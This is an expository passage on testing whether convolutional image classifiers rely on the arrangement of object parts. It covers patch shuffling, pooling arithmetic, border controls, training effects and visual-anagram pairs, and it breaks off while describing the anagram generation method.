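# Testing whether convolutional networks use the arrangement of parts: spatial scrambling and interventions at single positions

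## What it means for a network to use the arrangement of parts

A convolutional neural network is a deep learning model, common in image processing, that computes its output by sliding small filters over an image. When used as an image classifier, it computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. Most classifiers studied in this field were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes of animals and man-made things.

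A classifier may give a photograph of a bicycle a high "bicycle" score because the photograph contains wheels, a frame, a saddle and handlebars, wherever they are. The score may instead depend on both the parts and their arrangement, with the frame between the wheels and the saddle above. Accuracy on ordinary photographs does not distinguish these cases, because the parts of real bicycles are nearly always where they belong. Researchers therefore alter the image, or the activity inside the network, to change where the parts are while keeping the parts themselves.

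Arrangement here means the positions of an image's parts relative to one another. Many papers call this configuration, and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses "configural" for any computation that depends on the precise layout of the parts. "Shape" is a wider term. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) counts both spatial arrangement and contours as shape, while *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines shape by contours alone. A classifier could depend on the outline of an ear without depending on where the ear sits on the head, so evidence that it uses shape is not necessarily evidence that it uses arrangement.

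### Filters, channels and cells

A filter is a small block of weights, for instance three positions wide and three high. At each placement, the network multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, then adds the products and a constant, called the bias, to get one number. If the input has several values at each position, such as the red, green and blue of a colour image, the filter has a weight for each value at each position but still produces one number per placement (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). The network then applies a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

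One filter thus produces a grid of numbers, high wherever the input matches the filter's pattern. This grid is a channel. A layer has many filters, and their channels stacked together form the layer's feature map. A cell is one position of the feature map, and it holds one number for each channel. Suppose that the last feature map of a toy bicycle classifier has four cells and two channels, one responding to wheels and the other to frames. (Channels in real networks seldom have such tidy meanings.)

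| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | wheel 0, frame 2 | wheel 0, frame 1 |
| Bottom | wheel 4, frame 0 | wheel 3, frame 0 |

Because the same filter passes over every position, shifting the image shifts the channel by the same amount. This is called translation equivariance. An output that does not change under a shift is called translation invariant. Equivariance is exact for convolution itself but not for whole networks. According to Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, the steps that reduce the feature map's resolution disrupt equivariance, so even a small shift can alter a network's output.

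The region of the image that can influence a cell is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a plain stack of layers:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the filters in layer l, and sₗ is the stride, the number of positions a filter moves between placements. Two layers with filters three wide, the first with a stride of 2, give 1 + 2 + 2 × 2 = 7 pixels. Araujo and colleagues calculate 212 pixels for the last feature map of VGG-16, a widely used classifier from 2014, and 483 for that of its successor, ResNet-50. The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so even a corner cell of ResNet-50's last feature map can in principle depend on every pixel of the image.

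In practice, a cell depends much more on pixels at the centre of its receptive field than on pixels at the edge, because central pixels can affect it along many more paths through the network. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that in simplified networks this influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian curve. As the number of layers n increases, the theoretical width of the receptive field grows in proportion to n, but the width of the region with substantial influence grows only in proportion to √n.

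### Four accounts of a classifier

An experimenter can rearrange an image's parts among their existing positions, shift the whole object while keeping its internal layout, or remove parts one at a time or together. The effects of these three changes on the class score distinguish four accounts of what the classifier computes.

| Account | Permuting the parts | Shifting the whole object | Effects of separate parts |
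|---|---|---|---|
| Additive bag | no change | no change | add up |
| Co-occurrence | no change | no change | do not add up |
| Absolute position | usually a change | a change | may or may not add up |
| Relative arrangement | a change | no change | do not add up |

The word "bag" comes from bag-of-features models, an older technique that counts local features and ignores where they are. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, state the additive version exactly. Let ℓ(x) be the class score for image x, and let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be changes to well-separated parts of it. Then

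ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

If a model scores each part separately and adds up the scores, removing a bicycle's frame and saddle together lowers the "bike" score by exactly the sum of the drops from removing each alone. Brendel and Bethge remark that, for such a model, five loose wheels on an empty background are better evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

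A classifier that relies on the co-occurrence of parts avoids that mistake without using their positions. For example, wheels might raise its bicycle score only if a frame is also somewhere in the image. Removing the frame then lowers the score more when wheels are present than when they are absent, so the sum above no longer describes the score. But the classifier still scores a heap of bicycle parts as high as a bicycle.

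If a network uses absolute position, a wheel near the bottom of the picture adds more to the score than a wheel near the top. Permuting the parts usually changes the score in this case too, so it is easy to mistake for the use of relative arrangement. Shifting the whole object distinguishes the two, because it changes where each part is in the picture but keeps the parts in the same arrangement.

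A classifier that responds to the relative arrangement of parts must also combine them non-additively. Suppose the score were a sum of separate terms, one for each part, and shifting any part alone on a blank image never changed the score. Then no part's term could depend on its position, so permuting the parts could not change the score either. However, non-additivity does not imply that a classifier uses arrangement, because a response to co-occurrence is also non-additive. A finding that distant parts interact therefore does not by itself establish that their layout matters.

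Co-occurrence and arrangement are hard to separate in natural photographs. *Stranger Things* (2026) measured how strongly one direction dominates in the layout of pairs of object classes in a large photograph collection, as with riders above horses. The strength of this pattern was correlated with how strongly the two classes tend to appear together. The study found no measurable effect of arrangement on recognition beyond that of co-occurrence, but it tested a transformer and never showed the same pair in both a usual and an unusual layout.

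### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Many classifiers end in two steps that seem to settle the matter in favour of the additive bag. Global average pooling replaces each channel of the last feature map with its mean over all cells. A linear classifier then computes each class score, or logit, as a weighted sum of those means plus a bias. Write x₁, …, x_N for the N cells, each a list of channel values, and w and b for the weights and bias of one class. The logit is

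z = w · [(1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ] + b = (1/N) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ + b)

The two sides are equal because a weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sums, and because averaging N copies of b gives b. In the toy feature map, let the bicycle weights be 1 for wheels and 2 for frames, with a bias of −1. The channel means are 1.75 and 0.75, so the logit is 1.75 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.25. The four cells' scores are 3, 1, 3 and 2, and their mean is also 2.25. Rearranging the cells changes only the order in which these scores are added, so the logit stays the same.

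Karjauv's *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) used this identity to read class scores from single cells of standard classifiers. For ResNet-50, the correct class had the top score in at least one cell on the object in 94.3 per cent of ImageNet validation images. Accuracy for the whole image was 80.3 per cent, though a grid of cells offers many chances to be right.

In the derivation, the order of the cells doesn't matter because the network averages over them. The thesis *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) observes that this averaging treats the positions as a set. Taking the maximum over cells also discards their order. The cells' effects add up because the classifier is linear. With a non-linear classifier, the order would still be irrelevant, but the effects would no longer add up.

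In older designs, exchanging two cells of the last feature map generally changes the result, because these designs flatten the map into one long list and give every cell its own weights, so that z = Σᵢ wᵢ · xᵢ + b. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling as a replacement, partly because it "sums out the spatial information". *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in VGG-16, which originally flattens. Under shifts of up to 50 pixels, adding global average pooling reduced the average relative loss from 0.09 to 0.05. Some loss remained because the output of the earlier resolution-reducing steps still depends on where the image falls on their grid.

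The logit can still depend on the arrangement of parts in the image, because the derivation covers only the order of the last cells, not what each cell contains. Suppose a row has three positions, one holding part A, one holding part B and one empty. A filter two positions wide adds the amount of A on its left to the amount of B on its right, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. For the row "A, B, empty", its two placements give 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. For "empty, A, B" they give 0 and 1, with the same mean. For "B, A, empty" both are 0. Swapping the parts therefore changes this one-filter network's averaged output, while shifting the pair does not, which fits the table's definition of a response to relative arrangement.

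Absolute position can survive in a similar way. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed a small photograph in one square of an otherwise black grid and trained a network ending in global average pooling to name the square. The network was always correct, on grids of up to seven by seven. Shuffling the order of the channels after pooling reduced accuracy on the largest grid to 21.4 per cent, which showed that the channels carried the position information. One source of this information is padding, the border of extra values that networks add around an image so that filters can reach its edge. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, found that padding with zeros leads networks to encode position and that networks without padding do not encode it. Padding gives a cell near the left edge different surroundings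 from a cell in the middle, and a channel can learn to respond to that difference.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable*, measured how much layout survives pooling in ten networks, two of them convolutional, that convert images into vectors for comparison with captions. They pasted two objects on a plain background and moved them through four layouts: A to the right of B, below it, to the left of it and above it. Small classifiers trained on the feature grid before pooling identified the layout with 81 to 99 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 25. Similar classifiers trained on the pooled vector could tell a horizontal pair from a vertical one almost perfectly, but in nine of the ten networks they did little better than chance at telling which object was on which side. Swapping two distant objects roughly swaps the contents of two groups of cells, which barely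 changes the pooled vector unless the cells themselves record which side the neighbour is on.

"Part" and "arrangement" therefore have meaning only relative to a scale and a layer. Two eyes above a mouth are an arrangement for a layer whose cells each cover a single eye. Several layers later, one cell may cover the whole face, and the same layout is then a single feature that the network can average like any other part. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, show this dependence by building networks with receptive fields from 11 to 227 pixels wide and treating the features of each as object parts of that size. (They call the full receptive field the "effective receptive field", a term that Luo and colleagues reserve for the smaller region with appreciable influence.) A claim that networks ignore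 arrangement may be true at one scale and false at another. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, for example, concludes that trained networks encode local edges and the relations between them, but not how these fit together as a whole.

### Whether a task needs arrangement, and whether a network uses it

Studies of arrangement often confuse three questions that need different evidence: whether a classifier could solve the task without using the arrangement of parts, whether a given architecture can learn to use it, and whether a particular trained network does use it.

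Whether images can be classified without using the arrangement of their parts depends on the images and their labels. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks built so that no unit depends on more than a small patch of the image. With patches nine pixels wide, such a network had the right class among its five highest scores for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet images, so a good deal of ImageNet can be classified without any long-range layout. The researchers then repainted every image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removes the original textures and mostly keeps the large outlines. A network of the same design, trained and tested on these images, scored 10.0 per cent on the same measure.

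A network's capacity is a property of its architecture. ResNet-50 reached 79.0 per cent when trained and tested on the repainted images, so it can learn something that nine-pixel patches do not supply, but this may not be the arrangement of parts. Farahat and colleagues point out that a network with large receptive fields might accumulate local evidence in another way, and that only disturbing the layout of the features would show whether layout mattered.

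Whether a trained network uses the arrangement of parts can't be inferred from what its architecture can do or from what its task requires. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored only 16.4 per cent on repainted versions, while a network with the same architecture trained on the repainted images scored 79.0 per cent. Part of this gap may reflect the strangeness of the images. Geirhos and colleagues also showed both networks pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the outline or the texture, 22 per cent matched the outline for the network trained on photographs, compared with 81 per cent for the network trained on repainted images. Because the architecture was the same, this difference came from training. Similarly, even if ImageNet can be classified without using arrangement,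 ImageNet classifiers may still use it, since a network may learn a cue it doesn't need. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, tested use directly with animal silhouettes, disrupting their configuration while preserving the local features.

Finding information about arrangement inside a network does not show that the network uses it. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained a linear classifier on the pooled vector of ConvNeXt-CLIP, a convolutional network that ends in global average pooling, using real photographs of object pairs. The classifier identified the spatial relation in left-or-right pairs with 93.7 per cent accuracy, though only one object of each pair moved in these photographs, so it may have needed only the side of the picture that object was on. The network's own method of matching images to captions performed at chance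 when choosing between a photograph and its mirror image. A search through a million captions found a pair of captions that reached about 68 per cent on photographs held back from the search, so the vector did contain information that matching with ordinary captions had not used.

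## Shuffling patches of the input image

The most direct way to disturb the arrangement of parts is to divide each test image into a grid of k × k squares and put the squares back in random order. The experimenter then gives the shuffled images to an already trained network. The usual measure is relative accuracy, the accuracy on shuffled images divided by the accuracy on the originals, so a value of 1 means that shuffling did not reduce accuracy. Raising k makes the squares smaller, so testing several values of k shows the scale at which accuracy begins to drop.

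A random order still preserves a little of the layout. On average, one square lands back in its own place, whatever the size of the grid, and on a 2 × 2 grid one square is a quarter of the image. On a 3 × 3 grid, an average of one of the 12 pairs of neighbouring squares also keeps its relative position. Tao, Ibrayev and Roy (2024), in *Semantic-Syntactic Discrepancy in Images (SSDI)*, ensure that no square stays in place by moving each one to another's position along a randomly drawn cycle.

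Shuffling patches changes more than where the parts are. The grid ignores the boundaries between parts, so it cuts through wheels and ears, and most joins add a straight edge that was not in the photograph. A fall in accuracy can therefore come from the new layout, the cut parts or the added edges. If only the layout changed, a fall would rule out an additive bag and a reliance on co-occurrence alone. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which describes patch shuffling as a widely adopted diagnostic, however, treats its results as direct evidence that one of its networks relies on shape extending across patches. High accuracy is easier to interpret, because it shows that the network can classify the images despite all these changes.

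### People and networks on the same photographs

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, by Burgert, Stoll, Rota and Demir, compares networks with people. The researchers took 50 photographs in each of 16 everyday categories, mostly those a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. Twenty people viewed the photographs for 200 milliseconds each, saw a burst of visual noise after each one, and then chose a category name or pressed "not clear". Each person saw a given photograph in only one of five versions: original, shuffled on a 3 × 3 grid, shuffled on a 6 × 6 grid, smoothed to reduce texture, or greyscale. The images were 224 pixels wide, so the squares were about 75 pixels wide on the 3 × 3 grid and 37 on the 6 × 6 grid.

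For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes belonging to a category, such as the many breeds of dog, and counted an answer as correct only if the total exceeded 0.5. The table gives relative accuracies for people and for six of the twelve networks.

| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on captions) | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 |
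| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent convolutional design) | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 |
| EfficientNet | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.795 | 0.217 | 0.761 |

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the difference between 0.276 and 0.618 comes from training. The threshold of 0.5 also lowers the scores, because it counts a correct answer with low confidence as an error. When Burgert and colleagues instead took the highest-scoring category as the answer, the standard ResNet-50 rose from 0.276 to 0.361 on the fine grid and ConvNeXtV2 from 0.647 to 0.748. They correctly describe the pattern across conditions as nearly the same under both rules, but under the second rule ConvNeXtV2 nearly matches the human figure of 0.763.

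### The case for "local shape"

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and not, as Geirhos and colleagues had argued, on texture. By local shape they mean structure at the scale of an object's parts. Their evidence is the difference between the columns of the table. The standard ResNet-50 loses about a fifth of its accuracy under smoothing, which blurs fine surface detail but keeps strong edges. It loses nearly three quarters when squares are shuffled on the fine grid, although the texture inside each square is unchanged. A network that relied mainly on texture should show the opposite pattern. Shuffling on the coarse grid breaks up the object's overall outline, but the network loses only 17 per cent, so the outline cannot be the main cue either. They settle on local shape because the fine grid destroys it and the coarse grid mostly preserves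 it.

The pattern also holds beyond the 16 categories, across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Mean relative accuracy was 0.24 after shuffling on the fine grid and 0.62 after smoothing, and shuffling reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88 per cent of classes. Shuffling had unusually little effect on some classes, including corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, where a small piece of the surface is often enough for recognition. ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite images lost less accuracy from shuffling, and more from smoothing, than those trained on ordinary photographs.

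The comparison would be fair only if the two treatments were about equally strong. By the paper's measures, smoothing removed about half of the texture, while shuffling on the 6 × 6 grid removed more than 80 per cent of the edge structure. These percentages are not on a common scale, but they give no reason to think that the treatments were equally strong. The texture measures also cannot detect the new edges that shuffling creates. They compare the fine detail in the altered image with that in the original and cap the ratio at 1, so a shuffled image full of new edges still scores 1.000 for preserved texture.

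Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the method does not fully account for low-level texture and that it expresses its results as ratios. When they applied it to three ResNet-50s whose training was meant to encourage the use of shape, the results indicated a shift towards texture. This counts against the method only if the training worked as intended. Like Burgert and colleagues, however, they found no strong reliance on texture in an ordinary ResNet-50 when they used their own test.

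Even if the conclusion about texture is right, "local shape" includes contours as well as arrangement, and shuffling disturbs both. To help separate the two, Burgert and colleagues also rotated each square in place, which breaks only the contours at the joins and turns the parts themselves. The results correlated strongly with those of shuffling across most of their datasets. This suggests that broken contours, which both treatments produce, cause much of the damage, although curves can correlate and still differ in height, and the turning of the parts may also contribute.

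The opposite test keeps the blocks in place and shuffles the pixels inside them. In *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (2022), accuracy rose with block size when whole blocks were shuffled, but fell with block size when all the pixels within each block were shuffled. Keeping large blocks in the right places is therefore of little use once the pixels inside them are scrambled.

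### What the added edges cost

Burgert and colleagues ran a control for the joins between patches. They shuffled an image, copied the two-pixel strips along its joins, and pasted them onto the unshuffled original. The resulting image has the same grid of lines as the shuffled version, but the parts of the object stay in place and nearly whole. If the lines alone cause the drop in accuracy, it should be as large with these images as with shuffled ones.

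The last column below is not in the paper. It divides the loss from borders alone by the loss from shuffling, taking 1 as the starting point for both. (The figures must be relative accuracies, since ConvNeXtV2 scores 0.991 with borders on a 2 × 2 grid but only 0.940 on the original images.)

| Network | Grid | Borders only | Shuffled | Share of loss that borders could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
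| ResNet-50, standard | 4 × 4 | 0.809 | 0.548 | 42% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 8 × 8 | 0.540 | 0.069 | 49% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 4 × 4 | 0.870 | 0.837 | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 8 × 8 | 0.554 | 0.344 | 68% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4 × 4 | 0.957 | 0.859 | 30% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 × 8 | 0.911 | 0.347 | 14% |

For the standard ResNet-50 on the 8 × 8 grid, for example, borders alone lower the score by 1 − 0.540 = 0.460 and shuffling lowers it by 1 − 0.069 = 0.931, so the loss from borders is 49 per cent of the loss from shuffling. Burgert and colleagues correctly conclude that the borders do not explain the results by themselves, because every shuffled score is lower than the corresponding score with borders. But the borders could account for about half of the standard network's loss, most of the loss in the version with modern training, and a small part of ConvNeXtV2's loss.

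These shares are rough. On the 8 × 8 grid, the strips cover about 12 per cent of the image with pixels from elsewhere and interrupt some contours, so the control includes a little of the damage it should exclude. The two kinds of loss also need not be additive. Another way to correct for the borders is to divide the shuffled score by the borders-only score, which on the 8 × 8 grid gives 0.13 for the standard ResNet-50, 0.62 for the modern version and 0.38 for ConvNeXtV2. The modern ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2 have almost identical raw scores, 0.344 and 0.347, but the ResNet-50 seems to fail mostly because of the borders, and ConvNeXtV2 mostly because of the other effects of shuffling.

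The control covers 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids, but not the 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 grids used in the main figures. Other tests handle the joins between patches differently. Scrambling a feature map inside the network leaves the image uncut, and building two objects from the same patches gives both images the same pieces.

### How much local detail survives the cuts

Besides creating borders, shuffling breaks up small features that lie across a cut. A simple calculation, which comes from none of the studies discussed here, shows how much this matters for a BagNet, a network that averages the scores of small separate windows, in this case 33 pixels wide. The network ignores all arrangement beyond 33 pixels, so in principle moving the squares should not affect its output.

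Along one side of a 224-pixel image, such a window can start at 224 − 33 + 1 = 192 positions. Within a square of width s, it can start at s − 32 positions. The widths of the k squares along a side add up to 224, so the number of starting positions that keep the window inside a single square is 224 − 32k. Taking both directions together, the share of windows that escape the cuts is

((224 − 32k) / 192)²

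| Grid | Width of squares | 33-pixel windows inside one square | Standard ResNet-50, relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 112 | 69% | 0.921 |
| 3 × 3 | 75 | 44% | 0.832 |
| 4 × 4 | 56 | 25% | 0.548 |
| 6 × 6 | 37 | 2.8% | 0.276 |
| 8 × 8 | 28 | 0% | 0.069 |

With padding, some windows also extend past the edge of the image. Counting these windows in the total, but not as intact, lowers the share of intact windows to about a third on the 3 × 3 grid and 2 per cent on the 6 × 6 grid.

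On the fine grid, then, nearly every window of the imagined classifier contains a join between unrelated squares. The classifier should fail there too, even though it ignores how parts more than 33 pixels apart are arranged. The standard ResNet-50's score of 0.276 is therefore not evidence that the network uses such arrangement. The score is consistent with a network that relies on the contours of parts, as Burgert and colleagues propose, but equally consistent with one that relies on a bag of small features. The two may be hard to distinguish at this scale, since a small feature can itself be a piece of contour.

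The coarse grid is the better test because it leaves many small features whole while placing the large pieces of the object almost at random. A network that needed the overall arrangement should therefore do badly. The standard ResNet-50 keeps 83 per cent of its accuracy and the modern version 94 per cent, so the networks evidently do not need the right layout of pieces 75 pixels wide for most of these photographs. However, the photographs were easy for a ResNet-50, and the task was only to tell broad categories apart, so a dog's head within one square may be enough to answer "dog".

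Tao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on the whole ImageNet validation set, with all 1,000 classes. It classified 80.9 per cent of intact images correctly. When every square was moved, it scored 77.4 per cent with squares 112 pixels wide, 71.4 per cent at 56 pixels, 57.7 per cent at 32 pixels and 19.2 per cent at 16 pixels. So the tolerance of large-scale rearrangement is not limited to easy photographs and broad categories.

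On the 8 × 8 grid this network kept 66 per cent of its accuracy, while Burgert and colleagues report 7 per cent for their standard ResNet-50 and 34 per cent for the modern version. Differences in the scoring rules and images may explain part of the gap. Training probably explains another part, since this network's accuracy on intact images is close to the modern version's and well above the standard version's 74 per cent. Results for ResNet-50 on shuffled images are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the training recipe and the scoring rule.

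### Moving squares and deleting them

Tao and colleagues also blackened squares instead of moving them, a comparison that patch-shuffling studies seldom make. The table gives the accuracy of the same ResNet-50, in per cent, when they moved or blackened the same number of squares.

| Squares changed | Moved | Blackened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 (112 pixels wide) | 77.7 | 71.7 |
| 16 of 49 (32 pixels wide) | 74.5 | 77.5 |
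| 32 of 49 (32 pixels wide) | 64.0 | 67.8 |
| 128 of 196 (16 pixels wide) | 39.4 | 65.8 |

Swapping two quarters of the image lowers accuracy by 3 points, while deleting two lowers it by 9. At this scale, the contents of a piece matter more to the network than its position. The opposite holds for 16-pixel squares, where blackening about two thirds of them lowers accuracy by 15 points and moving the same number lowers it by 41. Moving a square removes nothing from the picture as a whole, so loss of evidence cannot explain why it does more harm than deletion. The displaced squares must mislead the network, either by forming false contours with their new neighbours or perhaps by putting real features in places that count against the correct class. Only the second would be an effect of arrangement, and these figures don't separate the two. Tao and colleagues regard changes to squares smaller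 than 16 pixels as noise that destroys features, not as rearrangement.

### Scrambling without straight cuts

An earlier method avoids the grid altogether. Texture synthesis starts from an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels until certain statistics of a network's activations match those of a given photograph. For channels i and j of a layer, with activations Fᵢ(p) and Fⱼ(p) at cell p, the statistic is

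Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) · Fⱼ(p)

It records how strongly two channels respond at the same cells, summed over the whole feature map. Like global average pooling, this sum discards the positions of the responses. The resulting image has much the same local features as the photograph, but they are scattered across the frame and blended into one another.

Brendel and Bethge gave such texturised images to VGG-16. It classified 90.1 per cent of the ordinary images correctly and 79.4 per cent of the scrambled ones, a relative accuracy of 0.88, though people find many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. The result is more striking because VGG-16 flattens its last feature map and so could have learned to depend heavily on the positions of features, yet it classified most of these images correctly without their original arrangement.

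The method favours the network, however, because it constructs each image to preserve statistics of the network's own hidden activations. It therefore tends to keep whatever VGG-16 responds to and discard what matters only to a human viewer. Cells in deep layers also have large receptive fields, so matching their activations can keep large pieces of the object intact. The result does not carry over to other architectures, because this kind of synthesis does not work for ResNets. Brendel and Bethge suggest that this may be because distant image parts interact more strongly in those networks.

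### Training that resembles the test

Burgert and colleagues attribute the higher scores of modern networks to stronger regularisation, better data augmentation and longer training. Data augmentation alters the training images at random so that the network learns to tolerate the alterations. CutMix, a common form, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and trains the network to predict both classes in proportion to their areas. The resulting training images contain many objects cut off by a straight edge and surrounded by something unrelated, much like the images that patch shuffling produces.

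On the 6 × 6 grid, every network trained with CutMix scored higher than every network trained without it, according to the training settings in the appendix of the paper by Burgert and colleagues. The eight networks with CutMix scored between 0.437 and 0.758, and the four without it scored between 0.217 and 0.423. Augmentation in general does not seem to be enough for a high score. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNetV2 trained for as long as the modern ResNet-50, with several other augmentations but no CutMix, and reached only 0.217 and 0.423. The networks also differ in architecture and other settings, so this is only a correlation among twelve networks. The researchers assembled the settings from various papers and code, and they acknowledge that similarities between the augmentations and their own image alterations may have affected the results.

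The border control hints at what modern training changes. With borders alone on the 8 × 8 grid, the standard and modern ResNet-50s score almost the same, 0.540 and 0.554, but with shuffling they score 0.069 and 0.344. The modern recipe seems to improve tolerance of a dense grid of lines only a little and recognition of fragments in foreign surroundings much more, which is what CutMix would train. If so, the higher score shows that the network can identify an object from a piece of it, but not whether it uses the arrangement when the whole object is present. People, who scored highest on the fine grid, can recognise a bicycle from one wheel and still notice when its wheels are on top.

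### Adversarially trained networks

Other researchers looked for training that makes networks more sensitive to shuffling, which they took as a sign that the networks rely more on shape. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied networks trained on images with small perturbations chosen to cause errors. They scored each network only on images it classified correctly when intact. The results on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories, were as follows, in per cent.

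| ResNet-18 | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.8 | 51.5 | 10.8 |
| Standard training, underfitted | 75.6 | 33.4 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial training (one of the strongest versions) | 58.1 | 20.1 | 7.7 |

Adversarial training reduces accuracy on intact images, here from 83.3 to 66.4 per cent, and a weaker classifier might suffer more from any disturbance. The underfitted network, which trained on ordinary images but reached 69.0 per cent on intact ones, controls for this. Underfitting accounts for 18 of the 31 points between the standard and the adversarially trained network on the 4 × 4 grid, but for 1 of 9 points on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. Adversarial training therefore increases sensitivity to shuffling, by an amount that depends on the dataset.

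Zhang and Zhu infer that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and edges. The result is weaker evidence about arrangement, because the experiment doesn't control for the borders that shuffling adds between patches. They also found that these networks respond mainly to the contours of objects, so the networks may be especially likely to respond to the added borders as if they were contours.

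Two later studies measured the effect of adversarial training in other ways. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, compared a network's hidden activations for an intact image with those for altered versions. Their index is the network's tolerance of shifts, rotations and changes of size, minus its tolerance of patch shuffling, with a perfect score of 1. Adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's index by 0.08, although it raised its preference for outline over texture by 0.51 in the test by Geirhos and colleagues. Across 92 networks, hidden activations changed too little under shuffling, especially when the patches were large. The borders that shuffling adds cannot explain this finding, because they would, if anything, make the activations differ more. Kim and colleagues showed networks outlines and textures separately and found that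 adversarial training increased the use of neither, whereas augmentations that mix or mask images increased the use of both.

*RANDOM MASK* (2020) also treats a low score on shuffled images as a good sign. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 fell from 99.6 to 17.6 per cent as the pieces became smaller, and a version with randomly chosen units removed before training scored lower on every grid. The paper suggests that the masked network may be closer to human perception, assuming that people find shuffled images hard. But in tests by Burgert and colleagues, people did better on shuffled images than any of the convolutional networks, so a low score does not in itself make a network more like a person.

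### Training on shuffled images

In all these tests, the networks were trained on intact images and tested on shuffled ones, so part of their drop in performance may occur because shuffled images are unfamiliar. Training a separate network on each kind of image removes this difficulty. *Hidden Clues in WM-811K* (2026) did this with networks that classified defects in silicon wafers from maps of the failed chips. It trained three networks with the same architecture, one on the original maps, one on maps with the failed chips shuffled across the whole wafer, and one on maps with the failed chips shuffled within rings, which kept the number of failures at each distance from the centre. In each of three training runs, the original maps gave the best results, followed by the maps shuffled within rings and then those shuffled across the wafer.

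Since each network was trained on its own kind of map, the ranking reflects the information in the maps. Distance from the centre helps identify the defect, and the finer pattern of failures helps further. Retraining thus measures how much using the arrangement improves performance on a task, not whether a network trained on intact images uses it.

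## Testing with two objects built from the same patches

A matched pair of pictures avoids much of the difficulty of interpreting errors on shuffled photographs. Each picture shows a recognisable animal, and both are made of the same square patches in different orders.

A classifier whose answer depends only on which patches an image contains must give the same answer to both pictures. Since the pictures show different animals, at least one answer is wrong. This holds for any rule for combining patches, whether the classifier adds up evidence from each patch or responds to which patches occur together, and however much any single patch reveals about the animal. The same classifier could get every answer right on shuffled photographs.

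Good performance on matched pairs shows that the order of the patches affects a network's answers, but poor performance has several possible explanations, as it does on shuffled images.

### How sixteen squares can form a wolf and an elephant

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, by Doshi, Fel, Konkle and Alvarez, uses pictures that change from one animal into another when their squares are rearranged. A diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from images, makes these pictures. It creates each one from pure noise by removing a little of the noise at each step, guided by a text prompt.

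To make a wolf that turns into an elephant, the researchers draw a random order for the 16 squares of a 4 × 4 grid. Each step of the process then runs as follows:

1. The model predicts the noise in the current image, given the prompt for a wolf.
2. The program moves the squares into the second order, and the model predicts the noise again, given the prompt for an elephant.
3. The program moves the squares of this second prediction back into the first order.
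4. The program adds the two predictions together and uses the result to remove some of the noise.

If z is the current image, Π the rearrangement and ε the model's prediction, the combined prediction is

ε(z, wolf) + Π⁻¹[ε(Π(z), elephant)]

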